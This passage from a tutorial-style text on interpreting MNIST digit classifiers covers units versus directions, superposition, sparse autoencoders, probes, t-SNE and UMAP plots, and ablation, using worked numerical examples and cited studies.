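Weight images and preferred inputs usually show one unit at a time. A program could just as easily picture a direction, which is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. For example, if A and B are the activations of two units, 0.6A + 0.8B is a direction, and the program can search for the digits that maximise it just as it would for A alone. A single unit is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on the rest. A layer of 100 units therefore has infinitely many directions, only 100 of which are single units, so picturing only the units requires a reason to prefer them.

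### The case for single units

The usual reason for expecting single units to match single features is that ReLU acts on each unit's total separately, so each unit can apply its own threshold. If a unit with a bias of −0.5 detects only top bars, faint evidence for a top bar, worth 0.4, leaves its activation at zero. If the unit also responded to loops, faint evidence for both features, worth 0.4 each, would total 0.8 and activate it, although neither would be enough alone. Training can reduce such false alarms by giving each feature its own unit.

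Pictures of units also often look meaningful. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes units in a scene classifier that match particular kinds of object, although nobody had labelled those objects in the training data. If every unit worked like this, examining them one by one would reveal all of a network's features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the convenient case, in which each unit fires for only one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve.

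### What ReLU changes

Without ReLU, there would be no reason to prefer the units. Let h be the list of activations in a purely linear layer and V the weights that the next layer applies to them. Let R be a rotation, which mixes the activations without changing the norm of the list, and let R⁻¹ be the rotation that undoes it. Replace the activations with Rh and the next layer's weights with VR⁻¹. The next layer then receives

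VR⁻¹Rh = Vh

which is exactly what it received before. The network gives the same answer to every drawing, but the picture of every unit may have changed. A picture of a single unit in such a layer would show an arbitrary choice among equivalent networks.

In a layer with ReLU, rotating the units' totals before ReLU and undoing the rotation afterwards can change what the next layer receives. For example, if two units have totals of 1 and −1, ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the totals by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Undoing the rotation then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

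Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the network's output if their outgoing weights move with them, and neither does scaling up a unit's activation while scaling down its outgoing weights to match. These changes don't mix units, but units whose totals are positive for every digit image can still be mixed, because ReLU never alters those totals.

The units have a special place in the network's calculations, but each one need not detect something a person would recognise. According to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), nonlinear functions modestly encourage networks to concentrate meaning in single units, but many units still respond to several things.

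### Random directions look meaningful too

The best-known objection to picturing single units comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They ran the MNIST test images through a trained network and recorded one layer's activations, φ(x), for each image x. They then looked for the images with the highest values of

- φ(x)·eᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 for unit i and zeros elsewhere, so the result is that unit's activation
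- φ(x)·v, where v is a random direction

Szegedy and colleagues displayed the images that gave the highest values for each of four units and four random directions, and described what each row of images had in common. One unit's row mixed 5s, 6s and 9s, which they described as sharing a round stroke at the upper left. One random direction produced a row of 2s with a loop at the lower left. The random directions looked as meaningful as the units, and the same was true of AlexNet, a network trained on photographs. They concluded that units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that most of the meaningful information is in the layer's activations as a whole.

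The evidence for this is thin. The researchers judged the rows by eye and gave no scores. They don't say which layer they used. They also call the digit network convolutional, but their list of MNIST networks doesn't include one.

They also didn't repeat the test on an untrained network. The MNIST test set has roughly 1,000 images of each digit, many of them very similar, and similar images produce similar activations. The top ten images for almost any direction may therefore look alike, even if the direction is a random combination of raw pixels, so a coherent row might be due more to the dataset than to what the network has learned.

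Even in a trained network, random directions can look meaningful when every unit detects exactly one feature. Suppose unit A detects a flat top stroke and unit B a round lower stroke, and the direction is 0.71A + 0.71B:

| Digit | A | B | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

The top images for this direction are all 5s, so it looks as meaningful as either unit. Similarly, the row of images for one random direction in the experiment consisted mostly of 5s, and Szegedy and colleagues described that direction as sensitive to an upper straight stroke or a lower round one.

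The experiment therefore shows that a coherent set of top images is not evidence that a unit is special. It doesn't show that units and random directions describe the network equally well. Szegedy and colleagues note that such images don't explain behaviour on the rest of the possible inputs. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites earlier work in which units matched meaningful concepts more closely than random directions did. This is better evidence than a visual impression of a few rows of images, but it doesn't come from digit networks.

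### Polysemantic units

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. A unit that fires for both 5s and 7s may just detect the top bar they share, but it is polysemantic if it fires for the top bar of a 7 and the round lower stroke of a 5. A user can distinguish these cases by erasing the top bar from both digits. If the activation disappears for the 7 but not for the 5, the unit is responding to something else in the 5.

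*Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* examines a 16-unit layer in which one unit supports both 0 and 1, two digits that look very different. The evidence for this is the outgoing weights, which can't show whether the unit responds to two shapes or to something the digits have in common.

Polysemantic units are easier to spot in networks trained on photographs. The paper on grammatical number describes examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50 in 2024. One unit responded to lipstick and wild boars. Another responded to clock faces and combination locks, which both have round dials, and to tall ground-walking birds. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) sorted the image patches that most strongly activated such units in one layer and found that, for most units, the patches formed two or three clusters.

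One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

- top bar: (1, 0)
- loop: (−0.5, 0.87)
- diagonal: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's direction, adds the results and applies ReLU. If only the top bar is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0 after ReLU. The next layer recovers the feature exactly, even though both units help represent more than one feature. If the loop is also present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features appear at half strength. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning few are present in any one image. Elhage and colleagues trained small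 networks of this general kind and found that they learned such arrangements.

But polysemantic units also appear when a network has enough units to give each feature its own. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a small network with 16 first-layer units, trained on a task with only eight features. Training still produced polysemantic units, probably because there are many more ways to arrange overlapping features than separate ones. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) compares two hand-built networks that sort points into the four quadrants of a plane. The first has four first-layer units, each of which detects whether one coordinate is positive or negative. The second has three, each of which responds to a combination of both coordinates, and it recognises the fourth quadrant when all three are inactive. A viewer could easily label the units of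 the first network, but not those of the second.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer's features don't line up with its units, a program has to search for their directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that does this. It takes a layer's activations, a, and computes a longer list of numbers, z, called latents:

z = ReLU(Wa + b)

It then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its latent:

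a′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to reduce the loss

|a − a′|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed activations. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the sum of the latents, which encourages the autoencoder to represent each image with few of them. Each direction usually has a norm of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the latents smaller and the directions longer. *Position* (2025) describes an alternative that drops the penalty and keeps only the K highest latents.

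The example with three features and two units shows why the penalty helps. A loop on its own gives the activations (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder whose directions follow the units, with one positive and one negative direction for each, needs latents of 0.5 and 0.87 to rebuild them, which total 1.37. With a direction for the loop, it needs a single latent of 1. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the loss consists only of the penalty, which with λ = 0.1 falls from 0.137 to 0.1. The same holds for the diagonal, so training tends to find three directions in a layer of two units.

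The penalty can also make the autoencoder learn the wrong directions. Suppose a top bar and a diagonal occur together in almost every 7, and their directions are perpendicular. When both are present, separate latents for the two strokes would each have a value of 1, for a total of 2, while a single latent for the combination would need a value of only 1.41. The autoencoder may therefore learn a direction for "7" instead of one for each stroke. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* investigates this problem.

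### What sparse autoencoders find in digits

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden layers of fully connected and convolutional MNIST networks, with four times as many latents as units. They wanted to count features, not to picture them. For each latent, they calculated its share pᵢ of all latent activity over many images, and defined the number of effective features as

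F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F, the effective number of features, is 4 when four latents have equal shares. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, F is about 2.6, because one latent has most of the total. Dividing F by the number of units measures superposition, and a result above 1 means the layer has more effective features than units.

Bereska and colleagues used this measure to test a prediction from the 2022 work on superposition. If overlapping features make networks vulnerable to attack, adversarial training should reduce the overlap. It did in some networks but not in others. In MNIST networks with a single hidden layer, adversarial training reduced the number of effective features when the layer had 8 units and increased it when the layer had 512, even with all ten digits to classify.

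These counts are useful for comparing networks but don't give the true number of features in a layer. On an artificial task, Bereska and colleagues found that when λ was at least 0.1, the count levelled off as they added latents. When λ was 0.01, it kept growing as the autoencoder split features into finer pieces.

The type of autoencoder can also determine whether strokes appear. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained five types directly on MNIST images, each with 1,000 latents and about ten active per image. The type that used ReLU and penalised the sum of the latents learned directions that resembled whole digits, while the other four mostly learned pen strokes. The preference for combined features may explain the difference, but Costa and colleagues don't test this.

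The MP-SAE autoencoder chooses one direction at a time. It finds the direction that best matches the image, subtracts that direction's contribution and repeats the search on what remains. The directions with the highest average values looked like ideal digits, while the most frequently used ones looked like strokes. A viewer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the autoencoder had found digits or parts of digits, depending on whether the same 1,000 directions were sorted by average value or by frequency of use. No classifier was involved, so neither conclusion would be evidence of how a classifier works.

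If an autoencoder trained on a classifier's hidden layer finds strokes, they may come partly from the autoencoder's design, which would make them weaker evidence for the strokes-to-digits hypothesis. Comparing several designs, and repeating each on a copy of the classifier with random weights, would help to separate the effects of the design from what the classifier learned.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, point out that success in interpreting the latents is hard to measure when nobody knows a network's true features. A feature may also vary continuously, like the slant of a 1. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), autoencoders trained on points around a circle could slightly reduce their loss by dividing the circle among many latents. An autoencoder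 might likewise divide slant into ten ranges, with a latent for each, and a viewer would mistake one feature for ten.

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin argues that sparse autoencoders consistently leave some polysemanticity even when they reconstruct the activations well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders can also find interpretable features in a layer that doesn't use superposition, so finding such features doesn't prove that the layer uses it.

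### Rules over several units

Another approach keeps the original units but describes a property by conditions on several of them at once. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, replicated a method of this kind on MNIST. For each property, such as "the image shows a 7", a program builds a decision tree from the units' values. Each step in the tree compares one unit with a threshold and splits the training images into two groups. A path through the tree gives a rule, for example:

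unit 15 ≤ 0.68 and unit 9 ≤ 0.34 → property present

Formica and colleagues considered only paths that ended in a group where every training image had the property, and for each property kept the path that covered the most images. They then tested the rules on new images. Precision is the share of images satisfying the rule that have the property, and recall is the share of images with the property that satisfy the rule. These are some of the results for a pretrained convolutional network:

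| Property | Conditions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 99.9% | 90.2% |
| 7 | 27 | 99.8% | 52.9% |
| 2 or 7 | 42 | 98.7% | 33.4% |
| Line (1, 4 or 7) | 10 | 100% | 28.7% |
| Circle (0, 6, 8 or 9) | 52 | 99.0% | 30.2% |
| Average of all 14 properties | 23.4 | 99.6% | 60.3% |

When a rule applies, it is almost always right, but on average it misses two fifths of the images with the property. Recall depends heavily on the network. It averaged 82% for a LeNet-5, and ranged from 75% to 85% when Formica and colleagues trained the same design on different parts of the data.

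A rule can have more conditions than hidden units. The rule for 1 uses the same unit at least twice, requiring it to exceed 4.34 and later 5.34. That unit appears to be the logit for 1, since the rules for 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 each start with the output of the same number. At least eight of the 14 rules seem to use logits, and those eight average about 15 conditions. The five that clearly use a hidden layer average about 31, so rules over hidden units tend to be longer than the overall average.

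Formica and colleagues consider the rules compact enough for engineers to interpret. The rules are short compared with a list of every unit, but one with 31 conditions is still hard to interpret through pictures of units, because each picture would explain only a small part of it. A viewer would need to look at up to 31 pictures, remember a threshold for each and work out what they mean together.

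The length doesn't prove that the property itself is complicated, however. Some conditions may be there only to exclude a few awkward training images, since the method accepts no exceptions. The tree also considers one unit at a time, while the network's next layer adds units together. Suppose a property is present whenever A + B > 1, and the two activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rule

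A > 0.5 and B > 0.5

is always right but catches only half the cases, because it misses images with, say, A = 0.9 and B = 0.3. Catching more of them would take more rules, with thresholds that follow the sloping boundary in small steps. A single condition on the direction A + B catches them all.

The same caution applies to inferring similarity between digits from the rules. In tests of 375 combinations of digits on a LeNet-5, the rule for "1 or 6" had a recall of 94%, compared with 88% for "6 or 9". Formica and colleagues had expected "6 or 9" to have the higher recall, and took the result as a sign that the network's reasoning differs from a person's. But a rule can cover 1s and 6s without any unit detecting something they share, because it may only require low activations in the units that respond to the other eight digits.

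## A hidden layer as a set of points

The activations of a whole layer can also serve as coordinates, making each image a point. If the layer has two units, the point lies on a plane, with one activation as its horizontal position and the other as its vertical position. If the layer has 100 units, the point lies in a 100-dimensional space. This point is the layer's representation of the image, and the MNIST test set forms a cloud of 10,000 points. A viewer can then check which digits lie close together without first deciding which units or directions matter.

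### Distances between digits

The simplest measure of closeness is straight-line distance. Hanada builds a deliberately tiny MNIST network with four units in each hidden layer, so every image becomes four numbers. If a 4 has the activations (3, 0, 1, 0) and a 9 has (3, 0, 1, 2), the distance between them is

√(0² + 0² + 0² + 2²) = 2

Rotating the whole cloud leaves every distance unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether the axes are single units or other directions. Rescaling a unit can change the distances. For example, multiplying the fourth unit's activations by 10 raises the distance between these two digits from 2 to 20. The next layer's weights can cancel this change, so two networks with the same outputs can give the same digit different neighbours.

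### A testable meaning of "abstract"

People often say that later layers are more abstract. We can test this if we call a layer abstract when it keeps the information that distinguishes the classes and discards other variation, such as slant, stroke thickness and position. The points for all 4s should then lie close together, however people wrote them, and away from the points for 9s.

The two-pixel contrast detector shows what this means. Its unit C is active only when pixel 1 is brighter, and its unit D only when pixel 2 is. Suppose the task is to tell whether the two pixels differ:

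| Image | Class | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | same | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | same | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | different | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | different | 0 | 1 |

The layer maps the dark image and the bright image to the same point, so it discards the brightness of images in the "same" class. It still preserves which pixel is brighter in the other two images, which the task doesn't require. The next layer adds C and D, which removes that information too.

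*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) measures both parts of the definition in a digit classifier. The researchers covered parts of MNIST digits with random patterns and trained a second network to detect traces of the pattern in the classifier's representation. When they limited how much information the classifier's weights could hold, the representation contained less information about the pattern and just as much about the digit.

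An extreme case is neural collapse, in which all the training images of a class converge on a single point in the last hidden layer. The classifier then picks the class with the nearest centre, as *MahaVar* (2026) explains. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) tests for this collapse in a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on 1,000 MNIST images. The spread within each class shrank most in the last hidden layer and least in the first. These were training images, however, and a new 4 with an unusual slant could still land far from the other 4s.

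*Neural population geometry* (2021) describes a less demanding test from neuroscience, which checks whether a linear classifier trained under some conditions still works under others. For digits, a program could train a classifier to separate thin 4s from thin 9s, then test it on thick ones. If the classifier succeeds, the layer may still encode thickness, but thickness doesn't interfere with telling the two digits apart.

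### Principal component analysis

Nobody can look at 100 dimensions directly, so programs squeeze the points onto a flat page. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this with a fixed calculation:

1. Subtract each unit's average activation, which centres the cloud on zero.
2. Calculate the covariance between every pair of units.
3. Find the eigenvectors of the resulting table. The one with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which the points spread out most, and the next is the widest direction perpendicular to it.
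4. Plot each image by its position along these two directions.

The eigenvalues show how much of the variance the plot leaves out. If a three-unit layer has eigenvalues of 6, 3 and 1, a two-dimensional plot keeps 9/10 of the variance. Projection can bring points closer together but never move them farther apart, so two digits that are far apart in the plot are at least that far apart in the layer, but digits that overlap may be well separated in the missing dimension. PCA also finds the directions of greatest variance without using the labels, so if slant changes the activations more than the digit does, the main axis will show slant.

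One remedy, used in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (2020), is to animate a two-dimensional projection of the cloud of points as it rotates, so that every possible view eventually appears. In an animation of an MNIST network's ten outputs during training, the network learns to classify 1s and 7s almost suddenly, after epochs 14 and 21 respectively.

### t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) gives up on overall distances and tries to keep neighbours together:

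1. For each image i, give every other image j a weight of exp(−d²/2σᵢ²), where d is their distance in the layer, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
2. Choose σᵢ separately for each image, so that every image has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, the perplexity.
3. Average the weights from i to j and from j to i.
4. Place the points on the page, often at random, and compute similar weights from 1/(1 + d²), using distances on the page.
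5. Move the points step by step to make the two sets of weights match. The largest penalties are for placing close neighbours far apart.

The size of a cluster in the finished plot doesn't show how spread out its points are in the layer. Suppose the distances within one isolated cluster double. Step 2 doubles each σ to compensate, and

exp(−(2d)²/2(2σ)²) = exp(−d²/2σ²)

so the weights stay the same, and so does the cluster's size on the page.

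The gaps between clusters are also unreliable. At a distance of 10σ, the weight before rescaling is e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². At 20σ, it is about 10⁻⁸⁷. Both are practically zero, so the difference between them has almost no effect on how far away t-SNE places each cluster.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) first links each image to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, often 15. The nearest gets a weight of 1, and the weights of the others fall with distance at a rate that UMAP adjusts for each image. If the link from i to j has weight a and the link from j to i has weight b, the combined weight is a + b − ab, so weights of 0.8 and 0.5 combine to 0.9. UMAP then pulls linked points together on the page and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart.

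UMAP's starting layout usually reflects the overall pattern of links between points, which can help keep related clusters near each other. But UMAP also adjusts for local crowding, and the user chooses how tightly points may pack together, so cluster sizes and gaps in its plots don't measure distances between the original points.

### MNIST before and after training

Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, used t-SNE to see what training does to a hidden layer. Their fully connected MNIST network had four hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units. They plotted the same 2,000 test images three times and calculated the neighbourhood hit, which is the average share of a point's six nearest neighbours on the page that show the same digit:

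| Points plotted | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 89.12% |
| Last hidden layer, random weights | 83.78% |
| Last hidden layer, after training | 98.36% |

The untrained layer's plot also showed clear clusters, although the researchers had expected that layer to separate the digits much worse than the pixels did. Since MNIST digits form clusters even without training, the evidence of learning is the rise from about 84% to 98%, not the clusters themselves.

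The trained network misclassified 17 of the 2,000 images. Several of these appeared in the plot as stray points in another digit's cluster, and many of the stray digits would be hard for a person to classify too. One 3 lay beside the 5s, and the network classified it as a 5.

Rauber and colleagues also followed the points through all four hidden layers. The first layer already separated the digits fairly well, and the later ones mainly tightened the clusters, which stayed in much the same places. Some of this stability may come from the method, since each layer's plot started from the positions t-SNE had found for the first layer. Without a common start, clusters can change position from one plot to the next. *Visualizing Learning Space in Neural Network Hidden Layers* (Cantareira, Paulovich and Etemad, 2020) names the lack of a stable space as a common weakness of such plots.

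The most useful finding came from SVHN, a set of real-world digit images. In the last hidden layer, each digit formed two clusters, one for dark digits on a light background and one for the reverse. The layer had kept a difference that is irrelevant to which digit an image shows. After seeing this in the plot, Rauber and colleagues converted the images to outlines, which removes most of the difference, and retrained the networks. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the fully connected network and 0.65 for the convolutional one.

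Rauber and colleagues also made plots in which each point is a unit, and placed two units close together if their activations were strongly correlated, positively or negatively. In a convolutional MNIST network, the units that best distinguished 8s from other digits were scattered before training and grouped together afterwards. This suggests that the network recognises an 8 with a set of related units rather than a single "8 unit".

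The researchers warn that t-SNE can create misleading patterns and that a stray point may disappear when t-SNE is run again from different starting positions. They also say that clear clusters mean the classes are easy to separate, but that classes may be easy to separate even when their clusters overlap. Utrecht University's page about the work is less cautious. It notes that the digit 4 separates less well than the others in an MNIST plot and concludes that the network needs more training on 4s.

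### Linear probes

A probe measures separation in the layer itself, without flattening it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, take a layer's activations h and train a classifier with no hidden layer to predict the digit:

probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

Training the probe changes only its weights W and biases b, not the network. The probe's error on new images shows how well weighted sums of the activations can separate the classes.

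The contrast detector shows why a later layer can be easier to read. No weighted sum of the raw pixels can exceed a threshold for both (1, 0) and (0, 1) while staying below it for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). After the first layer, the rule C + D > 0.5 classifies all four images correctly. The layer adds no information, since everything in it comes from the pixels. Alain and Bengio stress that later layers can only lose information about the image, but they can put what remains into a more convenient form.

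The MNIST network had two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, with probes before and after each convolution, activation function and pooling step. Even with random weights, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% through the network, with the biggest improvement at the first ReLU. After training, the error fell at every step except for a small rise just before the ReLU of the first fully connected layer.

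The same pattern is clearer in ResNet-50, a much deeper network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes:

| Where the probe reads | Error |
|---|---|
| Input image | 99% |
| After block 4 | 87% |
| After block 8 | 77% |
| After block 12 | 57% |
| After block 16 | 31% |

The early figures partly reflect how Alain and Bengio kept the probes small. They pooled each feature map into one number, which discards all information about position. This reduces the input image to three numbers, one per colour, so its 99% error is a poor measure of the information in the pixels.

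The trend also appears with nonlinear classifiers. Bíla and Farkaš (*In Search of Meaning*) trained them to detect four visual concepts in each layer of a three-layer MNIST network, and average accuracy rose towards the output.

### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

The standard objection to probes is that the network may not use the information a probe can read from a layer. For example, a probe could read the bright left column from unit A in the four-pixel network even if A's outgoing weights were zero.

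A related worry is that the probe does the work itself. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials. Their remedy, developed for language, is a control task: give each distinct word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Then

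selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scores 97% on the real task and 20% on the control, its selectivity is 77 points. If it scores 90% on the control instead, it can learn almost anything, so its 97% is weak evidence about the layer.

Control tasks need adapting for MNIST. A random label for each image can't carry over to new images, because each image occurs only once. A random label for each digit would carry over, but a good digit layer makes it easy to predict, because each digit always has the same label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a similar problem in language. Its probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By that measure it would have been the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a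 layer contains nothing that helps predict random labels. A simpler control for digits is to compare the trained layer with the same layer at random weights.

Even a selective probe may be responding to the wrong property. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) creates artificial activations in which the directions for a target property and an irrelevant one overlap to varying degrees. As the overlap grew, the accuracy of standard probes changed by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a measure of their sensitivity to the irrelevant property rose by more than 0.8. An accurate probe for loops could therefore still respond strongly to thick strokes.

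A probe can also fail when the information is present. For example, a linear probe on the raw pixels can't detect whether the two pixels in the contrast example differ. For this reason, *One axis and two features*, an account of solving an interpretability puzzle, uses a small nonlinear probe alongside the linear one.

None of these checks shows that the network relies on the information. Testing that requires changing the activations and seeing whether the predicted digit changes.

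### Testing for thickness and slant

Testing whether a layer has discarded handwriting style requires measurements of style. *Morpho-MNIST* (Castro, Tan and colleagues, 2018) supplies them for every MNIST digit. Its program measures thickness by enlarging the image, converting it to black and white, and finding the centre line of each stroke. The thickness is twice the average distance from the centre line to the edge of the ink.

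Slant is the angle by which the digit leans. Let S₁₂ be the sum, over all pixels, of ink × horizontal offset × vertical offset, with both offsets measured from the centre of the ink. Let S₂₂ be the sum of ink × vertical offset squared. Then

slant = arctan(−S₁₂ / S₂₂)

For three full pixels on a diagonal from lower left to upper right, the horizontal offsets are −1, 0 and 1, and the vertical offsets, counted downwards, are 1, 0 and −1. This gives S₁₂ = −2 and S₂₂ = 2, so the slant is arctan(1), or 45 degrees.

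With these measurements, the test could run as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict thickness from the layer's activations, separately for each digit. Otherwise, if 1s tend to be thinner than 0s, the probe could do well just by recognising the digit.
2. Repeat this with a nonlinear probe, on the raw pixels and on the same layer with random weights.
3. Make one test digit thicker and compare how far its point moves with the distance between two digit classes.
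4. Do the same for slant, and for position by shifting the digit.

If even the nonlinear probe does no better on new images than always guessing the average thickness, the layer has probably lost the information about thickness. If the probe succeeds but the point hardly moves in step 3, the layer encodes thickness only weakly. The Morpho-MNIST software can make the edits. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) uses it to set the brightness, thickness and slant of MNIST digits.

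Castro and colleagues didn't run this test on a classifier's hidden layers, and published results for thickness and slant in those layers are hard to find. They did train a LeNet-5 to predict thickness directly, with a typical error of 0.279 pixels, so a small convolutional network can compute it. In another experiment, they trained a LeNet-5 classifier only on digits with strokes under 3 pixels thick. It was markedly less certain when strokes were thicker than about 5 pixels, so it can't have discarded thickness completely.

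Studies of other properties also suggest that classifiers discard only part of the irrelevant information. *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance* (2018) shows that, on rotated MNIST digits, an ordinary classifier's hidden layer still divides some digits into several clusters by rotation angle. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks to classify artificial images by shape, texture or colour. Probes recovered the two irrelevant properties less accurately than from an untrained network, but better than chance.

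It is less clear that every layer discards more than the one before. *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes two earlier studies that disagree. One found that units became steadily less sensitive to shifts and rotations with depth, and the other found that units in the middle layers were the least sensitive to rotation, rescaling and flips. The two studies used different kinds of network and different measures, so neither result settles what happens in a digit classifier.

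### A drawing between the 4s and the 9s

Suppose a user draws a 4 with a thick pen, the network classifies it as a 9, and the drawing lands between the 4s and the 9s in a plot of the last hidden layer. A sensible next step is to find the nearest training images, measuring distance across all the units in that layer rather than between positions in the plot.

An invented layer with two units shows what this can reveal. Unit A's activation rises as the top of the digit closes, and unit B's rises with stroke thickness. The 9 logit exceeds the 4 logit by 10A − 5, so B has no effect on the choice. The drawing has A = 0.6 and B = 3.0, which gives 9 a lead of 1. If the other eight logits are much lower, the probability of 9 is about 73%. These are four of the training images:

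| Training image | A | B | Distance from drawing | Lead of 9 over 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick 4 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.30 | −2 |
| Another thick 4 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.41 | −3 |
| Thick 9 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Thin 9 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 1 |

Two of the three nearest images are 4s, although the network classified the drawing as a 9. This suggests that the drawing is a borderline case and that its half-closed top caused the error. The distances also depend on pen thickness, which does not affect this choice. The thin 9 has exactly the same lead as the drawing but is the furthest from it, and would be the nearest if unit B were ignored.

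In a real network, nobody knows in advance what each unit measures, so the neighbours can't show which shared property matters. Rauber and colleagues found two 7s in the SVHN training set that lay among the 1s in their plot, yet the network classified both correctly. The neighbours can also change with the layer and may include a mislabelled training image.

Small changes to an image may move its point further when the image is near the boundary between two digits. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) measures how sensitive an MNIST network's activations are to small steps along a series of images that turns a 4 into a 9. It describes the result as categorical perception, which means greater sensitivity near a boundary between categories than inside a category. A small gap in the top of a drawing that falls between a 4 and a 9 could therefore move its point a long way.

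The user can test the explanation by reopening the top of the 4 with the eraser and, separately, redrawing the original shape with a thinner pen. If only the first edit changes the answer to 4, the closed top is the better explanation. If the thinner pen also changes the answer to 4, the user can check whether it has widened the gap.

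## What a unit contributes to the decision

The effect of a unit in the last hidden layer is easy to calculate. Its contribution to a logit is its activation multiplied by its weight for that logit, and the logit is the sum of all the units' contributions plus a bias.

An invented layer of three units shows how a dim unit can matter more than a bright one. The biases are zero, and the logits for digits other than 3 and 8 are much lower:

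| Unit | Activation | Weight to 3 | Weight to 8 | Contribution to 3 | Contribution to 8 | 3 minus 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Logit | | | | 2.1 | 2.6 | −0.5 |

The network classifies the image as an 8. In a display of activations, unit 3 would be the brightest and unit 2 the dimmest, but the classification depends on unit 2. Without it, the logits would be 2.6 for the digit 3 and 2.1 for the digit 8, and the network would classify the image as a 3. Removing either of the other units would widen the lead of the digit 8.

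The contributions to a single logit can mislead too. Unit 1 contributes most to the logit for 3, but it raises the logit for 8 almost as much, so it barely affects the choice between them. A viewer has to choose which digits to compare, because a unit that strongly affects the choice between 3 and 8 may have no effect on the choice between 8 and 9.

If there is no obvious rival digit, a program can subtract a unit's average contribution to all ten logits from its contribution to each one, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) suggest in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. They also recommend measuring contributions to logits instead of probabilities, because probabilities level off. With only two digits in contention, a logit lead of 5 gives a probability of 99.3%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. Two units that each add 5 to the lead contribute equally,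 but if measured by probability, the second would seem to add less than one percentage point.

### Zero, mean and borrowed activations

This calculation is exact only for the last hidden layer. An earlier unit's activation passes through other units and their ReLUs before it reaches the logits, so its outgoing weights alone don't determine its full effect. The usual approach is ablation, which means replacing the unit's activation, running the rest of the forward pass and measuring the change in the output.

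The replacement can be zero, the unit's mean activation over many images, or the activation it has on one other image. The choice can change the conclusion. These are some possible results for unit 2:

| Replacement | Activation | Logit for 3 | Logit for 8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 8 |
| Zero | 0 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Mean over the training images | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 8 |
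| Borrowed from a 3 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Borrowed from another 8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 8 |

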